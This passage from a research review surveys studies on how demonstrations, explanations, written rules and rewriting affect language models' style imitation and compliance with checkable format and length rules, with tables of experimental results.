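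A more serious concern is that the same eight features appear in the instructions for writing explanations, the final writing prompt and the judge's instructions. The model therefore learns to correct what the judge will check. However, the written style guide covered the same eight features and did not raise the score, so the list alone was not enough.

TICL had another advantage over plain demonstrations. Cho and colleagues used a model judge to pick the version of TICL's prompt that did best on the two spare texts, but they made no such selection for the plain demonstrations. When they used TICL's final version instead, GPT-4o's win rate dropped from 31.0% to 22.5%, barely above the 21.0% for plain demonstrations. Claude's win rate hardly changed, from 54.5% to 54.0%. The evidence that TICL itself improves the imitation is therefore stronger for Claude than for GPT-4o.

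Human raters would help settle the matter, but they also disagree about style. In a small study by Jangra and colleagues, people agreed 64% of the time on which text was better in style, and 78% of the time on which was better in content. A convincing human test of TICL would need several raters for each pair of texts.

### The cost of building the prompt

Four passes through seven texts require up to 56 calls to the model for each author, 28 for attempts and 28 for explanations, plus the calls needed to choose the best version. After that, a new text takes only one call, but the model has to read the whole prompt each time. One of the essay tasks asked for about 500 words, so if every attempt failed, the 28 essays would add about 14,000 words to the prompt, not counting the explanations. Providers often charge less for repeated text at the start of a prompt.

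The method also needs a capable model. In early trials with Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the models kept writing in the style of the rejected attempts, even though the prompt labelled these as examples to avoid. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with long prompts. A finished prompt also works poorly with another model, so anyone who switches models has to build the prompt again.

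A user can try the same idea by hand with far fewer resources. The user can ask the model for a text they have already written themselves, compare the result with the original, and add the model's attempt to the prompt with a few sentences on what is wrong with it. Cho and colleagues did not test how much of the benefit a single round would bring.

### What an explanation adds to the samples

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* helps distinguish an explanation of a mistake from a description of an author. Patel and colleagues had three recent models write research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts in the style of individual users, with four samples from each user. In the fullest version, the model first filled in a profile of 28 aspects of the user's style, with quotations and habits to avoid. It then wrote a draft from the samples and revised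 it twice using the profile. The table shows a model judge's style scores, averaged over the three models and three kinds of text.

| Material in the prompt | Average style score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Task only | 2.25 |
| Samples and a brief instruction, such as to follow their patterns | 2.46 |
| Samples and an instruction to identify the user's habits and check the draft against them | 2.64 |
| Written profile without the samples | 2.66 |
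| Samples, written profile and two revisions | 2.67 |

The written profile and the two revisions added only 0.04 points to what one well-worded instruction achieved. That instruction had the model look for the habits itself without writing them down. Its result also shows that a prompt with samples can improve without any explanation.

The profile did surprisingly well on its own, but largely because it enforced formatting rules. For every model and kind of text, the judge scored vocabulary lower when the model wrote from the profile alone than when it wrote from the samples. The texts written from the profile alone also shared fewer words with the user's real writing. A profile can state that someone writes in one long paragraph, but it conveys their choice of words poorly compared with samples. The judge was GPT-5.4-nano, which was also one of the three models, so small differences between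 these scores deserve little weight.

The profile and TICL's style guide restate what is already in the samples, which may be why neither added much. TICL's explanations add new information by describing how the model's own writing differs from the author's. Patel and colleagues found further signs that this comparison matters. When they gave the model the user's real text during revision, the result moved much closer to that text for two of the three models. With the same revision prompt but no real text, there was almost no change. But part of the improvement came from copying. For one model, 57% of the abstracts revised with the real text in view shared a run of eight words with it that appeared in neither the task nor the samples, compared with 13% of those written without it. TICL avoids this problem because its explanations concern earlier tasks and the model is never shown the text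 it has to match.

More samples would probably not have had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of samples from two to ten, the imitations barely changed, whereas explanations improved imitations even when the model already had the author's other texts. The two studies used different measures, and nobody has compared an explanation with an extra sample of equal length in one experiment. Still, another sample mainly shows the model the same style again, and the model may keep making the same mistake.

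These explanations all identify what is wrong with a text or typical of an author, but none gives the reason for a rule. A model told "Don't use exclamation marks, because these readers have just had bad news" might also drop a joke that the rule alone would allow. None of these experiments compared an instruction with and without its reason, so they cannot show whether the reason helps. Testing this would require texts in which the rule and its purpose call for different choices, because otherwise a model that only follows the rule would look the same as one that uses the reason.

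## Rules that a program can check: labels, lengths and formats

Rules such as "answer with a single letter", "use at most fifty words" or "put the names in a table" make up only a small part of most styles. But a program can check them, so they allow a more exact test of how definitions, examples and explanations affect adherence.

### A label from a fixed set

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested a very simple rule. They gave models multiple-choice questions and told them to respond with only the label of the correct option. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, depending on the version. An output was acceptable if it belonged to the requested set, even if the answer was wrong. If the prompt asked for a letter and the correct answer was "A", "B" was acceptable but "1" was not.

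Twenty instruction-tuned models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question. They answered once with the instruction alone and once with three preceding solved questions that used the same kind of label. The table shows how often their outputs were acceptable.

| Labels | No examples | Three examples | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 51.2% | 58.2% | 14% |
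| Numbers | 98.8% | 99.4% | 48% |
| Roman numerals | 44.1% | 56.1% | 22% |
| Average | 64.7% | 71.2% | 18% |

The 48% for numbers means little, because there was only about one percentage point left to gain.

Three of Meta's Llama models, one with 8 billion weights and two with 70 billion, accounted for almost all of the average gain of 6.4 points. Each gained 36 to 41 points, while the other 17 models gained 0.7 points on average. Acceptable outputs became more common in 12 models and less common in 8. The difference between a model's best and worst kind of label shrank in 10 models, and the average difference fell from 54.7 to 45.0 points.

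Lim and Lim found no statistically significant improvement for any kind of label. Their test ranks the models' changes by size, so a gain of 40 points counts for little more than one of 14. The result therefore shows that examples do not help consistently across models, but the three large gains may still be real, since each was measured on at least several hundred questions.

Larger models did not benefit more reliably than smaller ones. These are the averages over the three kinds of label for Alibaba's Qwen models:

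| Qwen model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| 1.5B | 40.1% | 42.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 48.5% |
| 7B | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| 14B | 95.1% | 91.7% |
| 32B | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| 72B | 84.7% | 93.6% |

Without examples, compliance rose sharply between 3 and 7 billion weights. The 7B, 14B and 32B models started at about the same level, but adding examples lowered compliance by 9 points for the 7B model and 3 points for the 14B model, and raised it by 1 point for the 32B model.

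In many failures, the model answered with a number when the prompt asked for a letter or a Roman numeral. Lim and Lim counted the models whose outputs were acceptable more than 80% of the time. When they also accepted numbers, the count rose from 7 to 13 for prompts without examples and from 6 to 15 for prompts with them. The examples may have taught some models to give a bare label without teaching them which kind to use.

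Stating the rule seems to have helped more than giving examples of it. An answer counted as accurate only if it had both the correct option and the exact label. With Roman numerals, removing the instruction lowered average accuracy across 17 of the models by 8.5 points. Adding three examples to the instruction raised average accuracy across all 20 models by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance.

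Lim and Lim used only publicly available models with at most 72 billion weights and compressed them to run on a single graphics card. Leading commercial models would probably have made far fewer of these mistakes.

### Examples with written-out reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which helped one version of GPT-3 with reasoning problems. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that it can make the final answer less likely to follow the rules in the request. The paper used two tests, IFEval and ComplexBench. IFEval has 541 requests with one to three checkable rules each, such as a minimum number of words. ComplexBench has 1,150 requests whose rules often depend on one another, and is scored partly by programs and partly by a model judge.

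On IFEval, 12 of the 13 models listed in the results did worse when they reasoned first. Llama 3 8B dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. Li and colleagues then tried four remedies:

- **Examples:** the prompt included four solved requests for IFEval or three for ComplexBench, each with corrected reasoning and a corrected answer.
- **Self-reflection:** the model reviewed its first response and revised it if necessary.
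- **Self-selection:** the model read the request and decided whether to reason at all.
- **A classifier:** a separate program, trained for each model, made that decision.

The table averages compliance over the 13 models for IFEval and 11 of them for ComplexBench.

| Method | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 64% | 55% |
| Reasoning first | 58% | 52% |
| Reasoning with examples | 49% | 52% |
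| Reasoning with self-reflection | 62% | 50% |
| Self-selection | 58% | 55% |
| Classifier | 63% | 55% |

The examples were the worst remedy on IFEval. They raised compliance for six models and lowered it for seven, and the losses were much larger. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77.3% to 44.5%, whereas the largest gain was 8.3 points. On ComplexBench, the examples raised the average by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues describe the results as "only modest improvements", which overstates the effect on IFEval.

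By turning reasoning off for requests where reasoning was likely to do harm, the classifier recovered 87% of the average loss on IFEval and essentially all of it on ComplexBench. Self-reflection recovered 76% of the loss on IFEval but increased the loss on ComplexBench.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for the weak effect of the examples. Each example contained a request, reasoning and an answer, so it was long and only three or four fitted into the prompt. They also built the examples from mistakes made by particular models, which may have biased them towards those models' problems.

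The examples also had little to do with most of the requests. The four for IFEval were a haiku in Marathi, a list of famous mothers in the data format JSON, a short blog post without commas and a hotel advertisement without commas. These offer little guidance for writing an essay of at least 400 words, and may lead a model to write short answers. Llama 3.1 70B lost 33 points with these four examples but gained 6.6 on ComplexBench with three different ones, so it can benefit from examples. The experiment did not test whether better-matched examples would have helped on IFEval.

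Li and colleagues write that they scored the models' answers and not the reasoning. But in one of the cases they print, they count a comma-free haiku in Italian as breaking a ban on commas because the reasoning before it contained commas. If this happened often, the scores understate how well the final answers followed the rules.

### Rules in a sentence, in a list or with examples

The MulDimIF test by Ye and colleagues compares three ways of giving a model its rules, with 400 requests for each. The table shows average compliance across 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

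| Form | How the prompt presents the rules | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Woven in | In ordinary sentences within the request | 52.2% |
| List | As separate points after the request | 57.2% |
| Examples | After three solved requests with the same types of rule | 63.1% |

The prompts with examples also state the new request's own rules in words, so they are close to the woven-in form with three examples added. Compared with that form, the examples close 23% of the gap to full compliance. Putting the rules in a list closes 10% and adds almost no text. Sixteen of the 18 models did best with examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a clear exception, scoring 44.3% with examples, 53.5% with lists and 52.0% with woven-in rules.

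The three forms were tested on different requests, so the requests used with examples may have been slightly easier. Testing each request in all three forms would have made the comparison more reliable.

These examples matched the new request better than those of Li and colleagues did, because they contained the same types of rule, though sometimes with different details. For instance, one request asked for at most 50 words, and the three examples before it asked for at most 50, at most 20 and at least 150. A model that imitated the length of the third example would exceed the 50-word limit.

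In the third example, the question requires at least 150 words, but the answer, about educational standards in Ecuador, has only 143. People had checked the whole collection by hand, but a seven-word shortfall is easy to miss without counting.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule:

| Type of rule | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Content, such as a required keyword | 85.9% |
| Format, such as a table or a heading | 76.6% |
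| Language, including rules about capital letters | 76.3% |
| Length in words, sentences or paragraphs | 68.4% |

These figures appear to count each rule separately. The scores for the three forms appear to require a response to follow all of its rules, which would explain why those scores are lower. Length was the hardest type on average. Ye and colleagues do not combine the two comparisons, so their results do not show whether examples helped more with formats than with lengths.

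### Examples written for each request

A fixed set of examples cannot match every combination of rules that a user might think of. Zhong, Yao and He (2026), in *ContextIF*, therefore trained a model to write a new example for each request. Their prompt for this model illustrates the task with a request for a five-sentence story containing the words "need", "money", "computer", "bought" and "happy". The model has to produce three things:

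1. A summary of the rules, in this case a five-sentence story that uses the specified words.
2. A new request with the same kinds of rule, such as a five-sentence story with the words "cat", "garden", "sunshine", "play" and "joy".
3. An answer to the new request that follows those rules.

A second model then uses the summary, the example and the original request to write the final answer. Both models start as copies of the same model (Llama 3 8B in the main experiment), but only the one that writes the examples is trained.

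During training, the example-writing model makes several attempts for each request. An attempt earns one point for having its parts in the right order. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, awards up to three more, one each for an accurate summary, a request with matching rules and an answer that obeys them. The training then compares each attempt with the others for the same request:

**advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group**

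If four attempts score 4, 3, 3 and 2, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The best attempt has an advantage of about 1.4, the two middle ones have 0 and the worst has about −1.4. Training makes attempts like the best one more likely and attempts like the worst one less likely. None of the points depend on whether the second model's final answer follows the rules. The method assumes that a good example will lead to a good answer.

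The table compares several sources of examples on IFEval. Each score averages four versions of the measure, which differ in how strictly they treat small deviations and whether they count whole requests or single rules.

| Material added to the request | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to follow the rules strictly | 77.7 | (baseline) |
| An example picked at random | 77.0 | −3% |
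| Summary and example by the untrained Llama 3 8B | 81.0 | 15% |
| Summary and example by Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 400 curated examples | 80.3 | 12% |
| Summary and example by GPT-4o | 82.8 | 23% |
| Summary and example by ContextIF | 83.4 | 25% |

Random examples did slightly worse than none. On another test, LiveBench, they lowered the score from 48.4 to 43.7, while ContextIF raised it to 59.9. Zhong and colleagues suggest that random examples distract the model with irrelevant information. The fixed examples for IFEval may have had the same effect.

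Most of the improvement over a random example came from writing an example for the specific request. The untrained model's own examples scored 4.0 points higher than random ones, and the special training added another 2.4. Ordinary users cannot easily repeat that training, but they can ask a model to summarize the rules and write a matching example before it answers.

Zhong and colleagues also repeated the training with one kind of point removed at a time. Without the point for an answer that obeys its own rules, the final score was 78.5, lower than the 81.0 with the untrained model's examples. Without the point for an accurate summary, it was 79.2. Removing the point for matching rules or for the order of the parts lowered the score less, to about 81. A carelessly written example can therefore be worse than one the untrained model writes, and the most important check is whether the answer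 in the example follows the rules.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the summary from that of the example, because no prompt contained only one of them. Like a definition, the summary restates the request's rules in general terms, so some of the gain could come from repeating the rules rather than from the example.

The results are still good for a method that leaves the answering model unchanged. SPAR, a version of Llama 3 8B extensively fine-tuned to follow instructions, scored 83.1, about the same as ContextIF. With Mistral 7B, another small model, ContextIF raised the average on IFEval from 56.3 to 67.3, which also closes 25% of the gap.

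### Checking an answer and rewriting it

When a program can check the rules, another remedy is to have the model write an answer and then correct it. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested this in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* on 538 requests with two to ten rules each. Models followed a smaller share of the rules when a request had more of them. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the rules when there were two and 66% when there were ten.

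The most effective version had the model rewrite its answer five times and kept the rewrite that followed the most rules. With ten rules, the result depended on what made that choice:

| Method | Rules followed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 66% | (baseline) |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by a model judge | 70% | 12% |
| Best of five rewrites, chosen by an exact program | 75% | 25% |

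The model judge was right about whether an answer followed a rule only 73% of the time, so it often missed the best rewrite. The exact program had an advantage because it also scored the test, but a user who wants at most 50 words has the same advantage, because they can run the same count.

Rewriting the first answer also worked better than generating five new answers and choosing among them. Rewriting carries a small risk that the answer will follow the rules but no longer address the question, which happened in at most 7 of the 538 cases with ten rules.

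Elder and colleagues expected explanations of the broken rules to help the model with its corrections, but they slightly reduced the benefit. When models imitated a personal style, by contrast, explanations accounted for most of the gain from rejected attempts. A checkable rule already states what the answer should look like. If a draft has 62 words and the limit is 50, an explanation adds nothing that the model needs. Explanations also added little when a wrong calculation was shown next to a correct one. The explanations of broken rules may also have been wrong, because they came from a model judge whose verdicts were often mistaken.

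Some of the remaining errors come from rules that are hard to combine, such as a minimum of 300 words and a ban on repeating any word. Elder and colleagues estimated this difficulty by giving the model every pair of rules in a request and counting the responses that broke at least one rule in the pair. Requests with higher counts had lower compliance, with a correlation of −0.79 for requests with two rules and −0.37 for those with ten. However, a rule that is hard by itself also raises the count, so the measure does not isolate conflicts between rules.

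ContextIF and the exact program happened to close the same share of the gap, but they did so in different tests with different models, so this does not show that the methods are equally good. They could work together, since ContextIF changes the prompt and the program corrects the answer. Self-reflection, which had mixed results in the experiment with written-out reasoning, is a simpler version of rewriting in which the model has to find its own mistakes.

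### Layouts and counts

An example can show a layout completely. If the answer in a demonstration is a heading followed by a three-column table, it contains every feature the model has to reproduce, and the model can put new content into the same structure. An example can also fully show the use of capital letters, a fixed closing phrase or a single-letter answer, although the experiment with labels shows that models sometimes fail to copy even these.

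An example can show roughly how long an answer should be, but a 50-word example looks almost the same as a 53-word one, and the model still has to keep count as it writes a different text. GPT-3 often missed exact counts, and even the people who checked MulDimIF by hand let through an example that was seven words short.

The scores by type of rule fit this distinction. In MulDimIF, compliance was lower for length than for format. With ContextIF's examples, Llama 3 8B complied with 93% of IFEval's format requests and 80% of those about length. But Zhong and colleagues trained their example-writing model without length rules, and neither study reports how much examples changed compliance with each type of rule. The lower scores for length therefore show that counting is harder, but they don't show whether examples help less with it.

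Further training can make models much better at following length rules. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a reward for each rule its answer followed, and its compliance with length rules rose from 49.6% to 93.4%. A user who can't train the model can have a program count the words and send the text back for revision when the number is wrong. Layout can also make some counts visible, so a request for five points is easier to illustrate if the example numbers them from 1 to 5.

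## What a model takes from an example, and when examples hurt

An example can improve a model's output without teaching the model anything. Suppose a user adds the deadpan notice about the broken lift to the prompt, and the model then writes a good deadpan notice about the coffee machine. The model may have learned from the example how deadpan writing works. It may instead have been able to write that way already, and the example only showed which style the user meant. Or it may have copied surface features such as the short sentences. Readers would give the notice the same score in each case, but the difference matters once the user wants a style the model hasn't already learned, or a text for which the example's surface features are wrong.

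### Recognizing a task or learning a new one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) defines two of these possibilities. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of input and output in the examples, without using which output belongs to which input. It then does the task as it learned to in training. In task learning, the model works out a new rule from the pairs.

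If the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the model only has to recognise the task, because its training data contain many such reviews. If the labels are meaningless symbols, the model has to learn which symbol goes with which kind of review, and only the examples show this.

The gains from examples may be shallow, coming mostly from recognition and surface copying and hardly at all from learning. If so, this matters little to a user who wants a well-known style, but more to a company whose "friendly" style follows private rules, because the model has to learn those rules from the examples or from a definition.

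### Examples with wrong answers

The claim goes back largely to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), who gave models 16 solved examples followed by a new question of the same type. The questions came from 26 datasets and were either text classification or multiple choice. In one version of the prompt, each example had a random label, so a review that called a film tedious might be marked "positive".

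Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. When there are only two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, which might be enough for a model to infer the rule. So Min and colleagues also tested examples whose labels were all wrong. In three of four combinations of model and task type, these examples kept 92% to 100% of the gain from correct ones. In the fourth, the loss was larger, but scores were still higher than with no examples.

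Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The model seems to have taken from the examples what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the prompt was laid out.

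Scores also rose little after eight examples. Min and colleagues suggest that a few examples are enough to show a model a format or a set of labels, but that more would help it learn a rule. This could also explain why ten writing samples worked hardly any better than two for imitating everyday writers.

### When models do learn from the pairs

Later studies found that some models do use the pairs. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, marking positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive". Small models kept to the labels' usual meanings, but large models could follow the reversal and could also learn unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar".

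This need not contradict the earlier result. Min and colleagues tested all-wrong labels on models with 774 million and 6 billion weights, which may have been too small to override what they had learned in training. But size isn't the whole explanation, since random labels made little difference even to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion weights. Reversed labels give a model a consistent rule to follow, unlike random ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also reports that reversed labels usually made models perform significantly worse, which would not happen if the models ignored the pairs.

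According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, training a model to follow instructions makes it better at learning from pairs of inputs and labels, but increases its reliance on prior knowledge even more. Such a model might therefore write in its usual "friendly" style even when the examples show a different one, although the study tested labels, not writing styles.

Copying also explains only part of how examples help. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) compares an ordinary model with models trained to copy less from earlier text. All the models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one.

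### Familiar styles and arbitrary rules

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) included styles in such a comparison in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. Some tests asked for a familiar trait, such as answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic. Others used an arbitrary rule that no model could know beforehand, either a letter cipher or a lookup table that assigned a word to each input. They compared a prompt containing four examples with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The table shows how much each method raised the fraction of responses that followed the requested trait or rule.

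| Requested behaviour | Four examples | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar traits | +0.30 | +0.57 |
| Arbitrary rules | +0.02 | +0.87 |

On familiar traits, four examples achieved about half of the gain from fine-tuning, but on arbitrary rules they achieved almost none of it. This difference is only weak evidence that examples point a model to behaviour it already knows rather than teaching it something new, because four examples can reveal at most four entries in a table of arbitrary rules, and even a perfect learner would fail on the rest. A company's style rules would be a better test, because a single example can illustrate a rule that applies to every text.

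Fine-tuning may also add less than it appears to. Gröger and colleagues recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed an input x, before and after fine-tuning, and split the change into two parts:

**change(x) = average change over all inputs + remainder for x**

Applying only the average change, which is the same for every input, preserved 88% of the gain on familiar traits. The differences between pirate answers therefore came from abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Examples seem to work differently, because their effect varied more from input to input. Either way, a model can adhere much better to a requested style without learning a new one.

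### Format without skill: a test on audio models

In *When Demonstrations Fail*, Piao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on six models that accept both sound and text. The models had to transcribe speech, identify a speaker's emotion or gender, or answer questions about a recording. Each request also had a format rule, such as answering in capital letters, using JSON or writing out the reasoning, so that format and content could be scored separately.

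The researchers removed clues from the prompt in three stages. This invented example shows what accompanied each recording:

| Stage | Text with the recording | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task and format stated | "Which emotion does the speaker express? Answer in capital letters." | HAPPY |
| 2. Task stated | "Which emotion does the speaker express?" | HAPPY |
| 3. Recording only | None | HAPPY |

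Any text removed from the examples was also removed from the new request, so in the third stage the model had only recordings and answers to work from. The next table shows how often responses had the right format in the first two stages. The last column gives the average for prompts with one to eight examples.

| Model | Rule only | Rule and one example | One example, no rule | One to eight examples, no rule |
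|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 40.1% | 55.7% | 22.6% | 40.0% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 95.5% | 98.5% | 33.8% | 71.4% |
| BLSP-Emo | 66.8% | 98.0% | 72.6% | 88.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.8% | 91.1% | 58.5% | 82.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 60.1% | 98.6% | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 98.7% | 99.7% | 69.3% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 91.9% | 99.2% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

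When the prompt stated the rule, one example closed 94% of the gap to full compliance for BLSP-Emo and 96% for Phi-4-Multimodal. Qwen2-Audio, the exception, gained nearly 16 points but still broke the rule in more than four out of ten responses, and further examples barely helped.

Most models did worse without the stated rule. DeSTA2.5-Audio followed the rule in 95.5% of cases with only the instruction and in 33.8% with only an example. BLSP-Emo and Phi-4-Multimodal, however, followed the format better with one example than with the instruction. A user can't tell in advance which kind of model they have, but every model did best with both the rule and an example.

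The examples did not make the models better at the tasks themselves. Accuracy and transcription errors stayed mostly flat as the number of examples rose to eight. In the first two stages, the prompt already contained instructions, so the models did not need examples to identify the task. The examples could have helped only by making the models better at interpreting audio, and one recording of a happy speaker may not make it easier to recognize happiness in another voice.

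The third stage was harder because the model also had to work out the task. Format compliance held steady or improved for most models, possibly because the varied wording of the task descriptions had distracted them. But when the examples contained only short answers, the models generally did worse at the tasks than when the prompt described the tasks. When the examples also contained written-out reasoning, performance stayed close to its second-stage level. Piao and colleagues think the models inferred the task from the reasoning, which, like an explanation, describes in words what the recording alone left unclear.

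### What happened when the recordings and answers did not match

Piao and colleagues repeated the wrong-label test in the third stage with Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal. They paired each recording with another recording's answer. Format compliance did not change, and neither model became worse at identifying emotions. Only Qwen2.5-Omni became less accurate at identifying gender, and only with many examples. But both models became noticeably worse at transcription.

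The number of possible answers probably explains the difference. There were four emotions and two genders, so a list of answers was enough to reveal the task. A sentence paired with the wrong recording doesn't look like a transcription. Writing in a requested style resembles transcription in that the number of possible texts is unlimited.

In another test, the researchers blocked the models' attention to parts of the examples. Attention is how a model draws information from earlier parts of its input. Blocking the answers in the examples reduced accuracy on emotion and gender almost to zero. Random guessing between two genders would be right about half the time, so the models must have stopped giving either of the expected answers. Blocking the recordings did less harm in most cases, although it made transcription much worse and reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on gender to near zero. The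 models therefore relied mainly on the answers but also used the recordings.

This evidence comes from speech tasks, and audio models may be worse than text models at connecting an example's input with its output. Results with images are mixed. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about materials science images from 52.2% to 73.5%, but examples lowered the performance of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the same test. Some models can evidently learn more than a format from examples that aren't text.

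### The same pattern in mathematics

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a text-only study, found that examples can look more useful than they are if the scoring program is strict about format. The study gave recent models school mathematics problems, with or without solved examples. The prompt told the models to put their final answer in a box, but common scoring programs took the last number in the response instead, so models that followed the instruction could lose marks for a correct answer.

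Examples raised the scores under this faulty method because they led models to end with the answer in the expected form, but they did not improve the mathematics. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the prompt without examples did best.

They then tried examples with solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These usually worked better than the ordinary examples but rarely better than no examples. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most settings. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples, so it evidently made little use of their content.

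Weaker and older models, including Llama-2-7B, did gain from intact examples even with the corrected scoring. An example may help most when it contains a step the model would not have produced by itself. This agrees with the language-level experiments, in which describing the level helped most when naming it helped least.

### Open-ended answers need matching examples

Most of the tests with wrong labels used questions with a short list of possible answers. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, applied the same idea to longer answers. They started from URIAL, a prompt that Lin and colleagues designed to make base models behave like assistants without fine-tuning. It contains rules and three worked examples. The answers in the examples open with a friendly greeting, give numbered points or steps, and close with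 an offer of further help or a final reminder. Lin and colleagues had reported that base models with this prompt came close to fine-tuned ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested that result on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, role play and mathematics. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. In all nine pairs of models, the base model with URIAL had a lower average score than its fine-tuned version, though sometimes only slightly. The original GPT-4 base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.99.

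The researchers then changed the examples in several ways. The table shows how two base models and one instruction-tuned model scored on their first answer.

| Content of the three examples | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 7.92 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 | 4.29 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.53 |
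| Answers swapped among the questions | 5.04 | 5.69 | 6.09 |
| Answers to other questions in the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 6.62 |
| Answers to questions in other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 5.69 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.58 |

The base models gained almost as much from the answers alone as from complete examples. The examples helped mainly by showing what a good answer looked like, which supports the claim that examples convey style and format. The result is also consistent with using writing samples alone to imitate a person's style.

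But wrong pairs did far more harm here than in the classification tests. With answers from another category, the base models scored 2.4 to 2.5 points lower than with no examples. Zhao and colleagues stress that such answers have the wrong style for the question. The models may also have learned from the mismatched pairs that an answer need not address the question. Either way, an example for a stylistic request should be an actual response to a similar request.

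To see where in an answer the examples have their effect, Zhao and colleagues gave the base Mistral model existing answers one word or word fragment at a time. At each point, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words with and without URIAL. The probabilities differed clearly for the first few words and then became almost identical. Once an answer has begun in the right manner, the model seems able to continue it from the opening alone. The measurement used only 25 answers and one model, and the result may not hold for a style that depends on a surprise near the end.

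### The style of the examples carries over

If a model takes its style from the examples, changing only their style should change its answers. Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, tested this with base models. They selected 20 helpful question-and-answer pairs and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in several ways. GPT-4o then scored a model's responses to a set of 50 test questions. For each quality v, the effect of an example is:

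**value impact = average over the questions of (score for v with the example − score for v without it)**

A positive value means that the example improved that quality. These are the averages over the 20 examples:

| Rewriting of the examples | Depth | Engagement | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.19 | −0.56 | +0.34 |
| Introduction, numbered steps and summary | −0.42 | −1.63 | +0.74 |
| Longer | +0.42 | −1.47 | +0.24 |
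| Human-like tone | −0.57 | +0.75 | +0.43 |
| All three changes | +0.74 | +1.32 | +0.96 |

Each change carried over to the answers, but often with a side effect. Examples in numbered steps made the answers clearer but much less engaging. A human-like tone made them more engaging but less deep. Someone who adds an example to get a clear structure may therefore also get its dry tone. Combining the changes avoided these losses, so the side effects do not seem inherent in any of the styles.

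Examples also affected how models responded to other kinds of requests. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-7B scored 2.81 when all three examples were ordinary helpful answers, and 4.45 when one of the three politely refused a harmful request and offered useful advice instead. A model given only helpful answers may follow that pattern for every request, including harmful ones.

The size of these effects is uncertain because GPT-4o both wrote the new styles and judged the results. It may also have favoured long answers. Hua and colleagues say that their best examples for informative answers improved quality without adding length, but in their own figures all three models gave longer answers with those examples than with URIAL. Mistral 7B's answers averaged 277 words, compared with 197 for URIAL.

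A model can copy more than the general style of its examples, as Gemini 3 Pro did with the product reviewers' sentences. Examples can also reduce variety, as they did in GPT-5's picture captions. A user who wants many different texts in one style should therefore check a whole batch, since copying and repetition are easy to miss in a single output.

### Examples can lower the scores of instruction-tuned models

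URIAL helped the base version of Mistral 7B but not the instruction-tuned one. The latter already answered questions in a suitable style, so the examples had little to add. Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the prompt in turn and averaged over different choices of examples:

| Prompt | First answer | Follow-up | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 7.92 | 7.18 | 7.55 |
| With rules | 7.80 | 7.15 | 7.48 |
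| With rules and one example | 7.54 | 6.82 | 7.18 |
| With rules and two examples | 7.70 | 6.84 | 7.27 |
| With rules and three examples | 7.58 | 6.48 | 7.21 |

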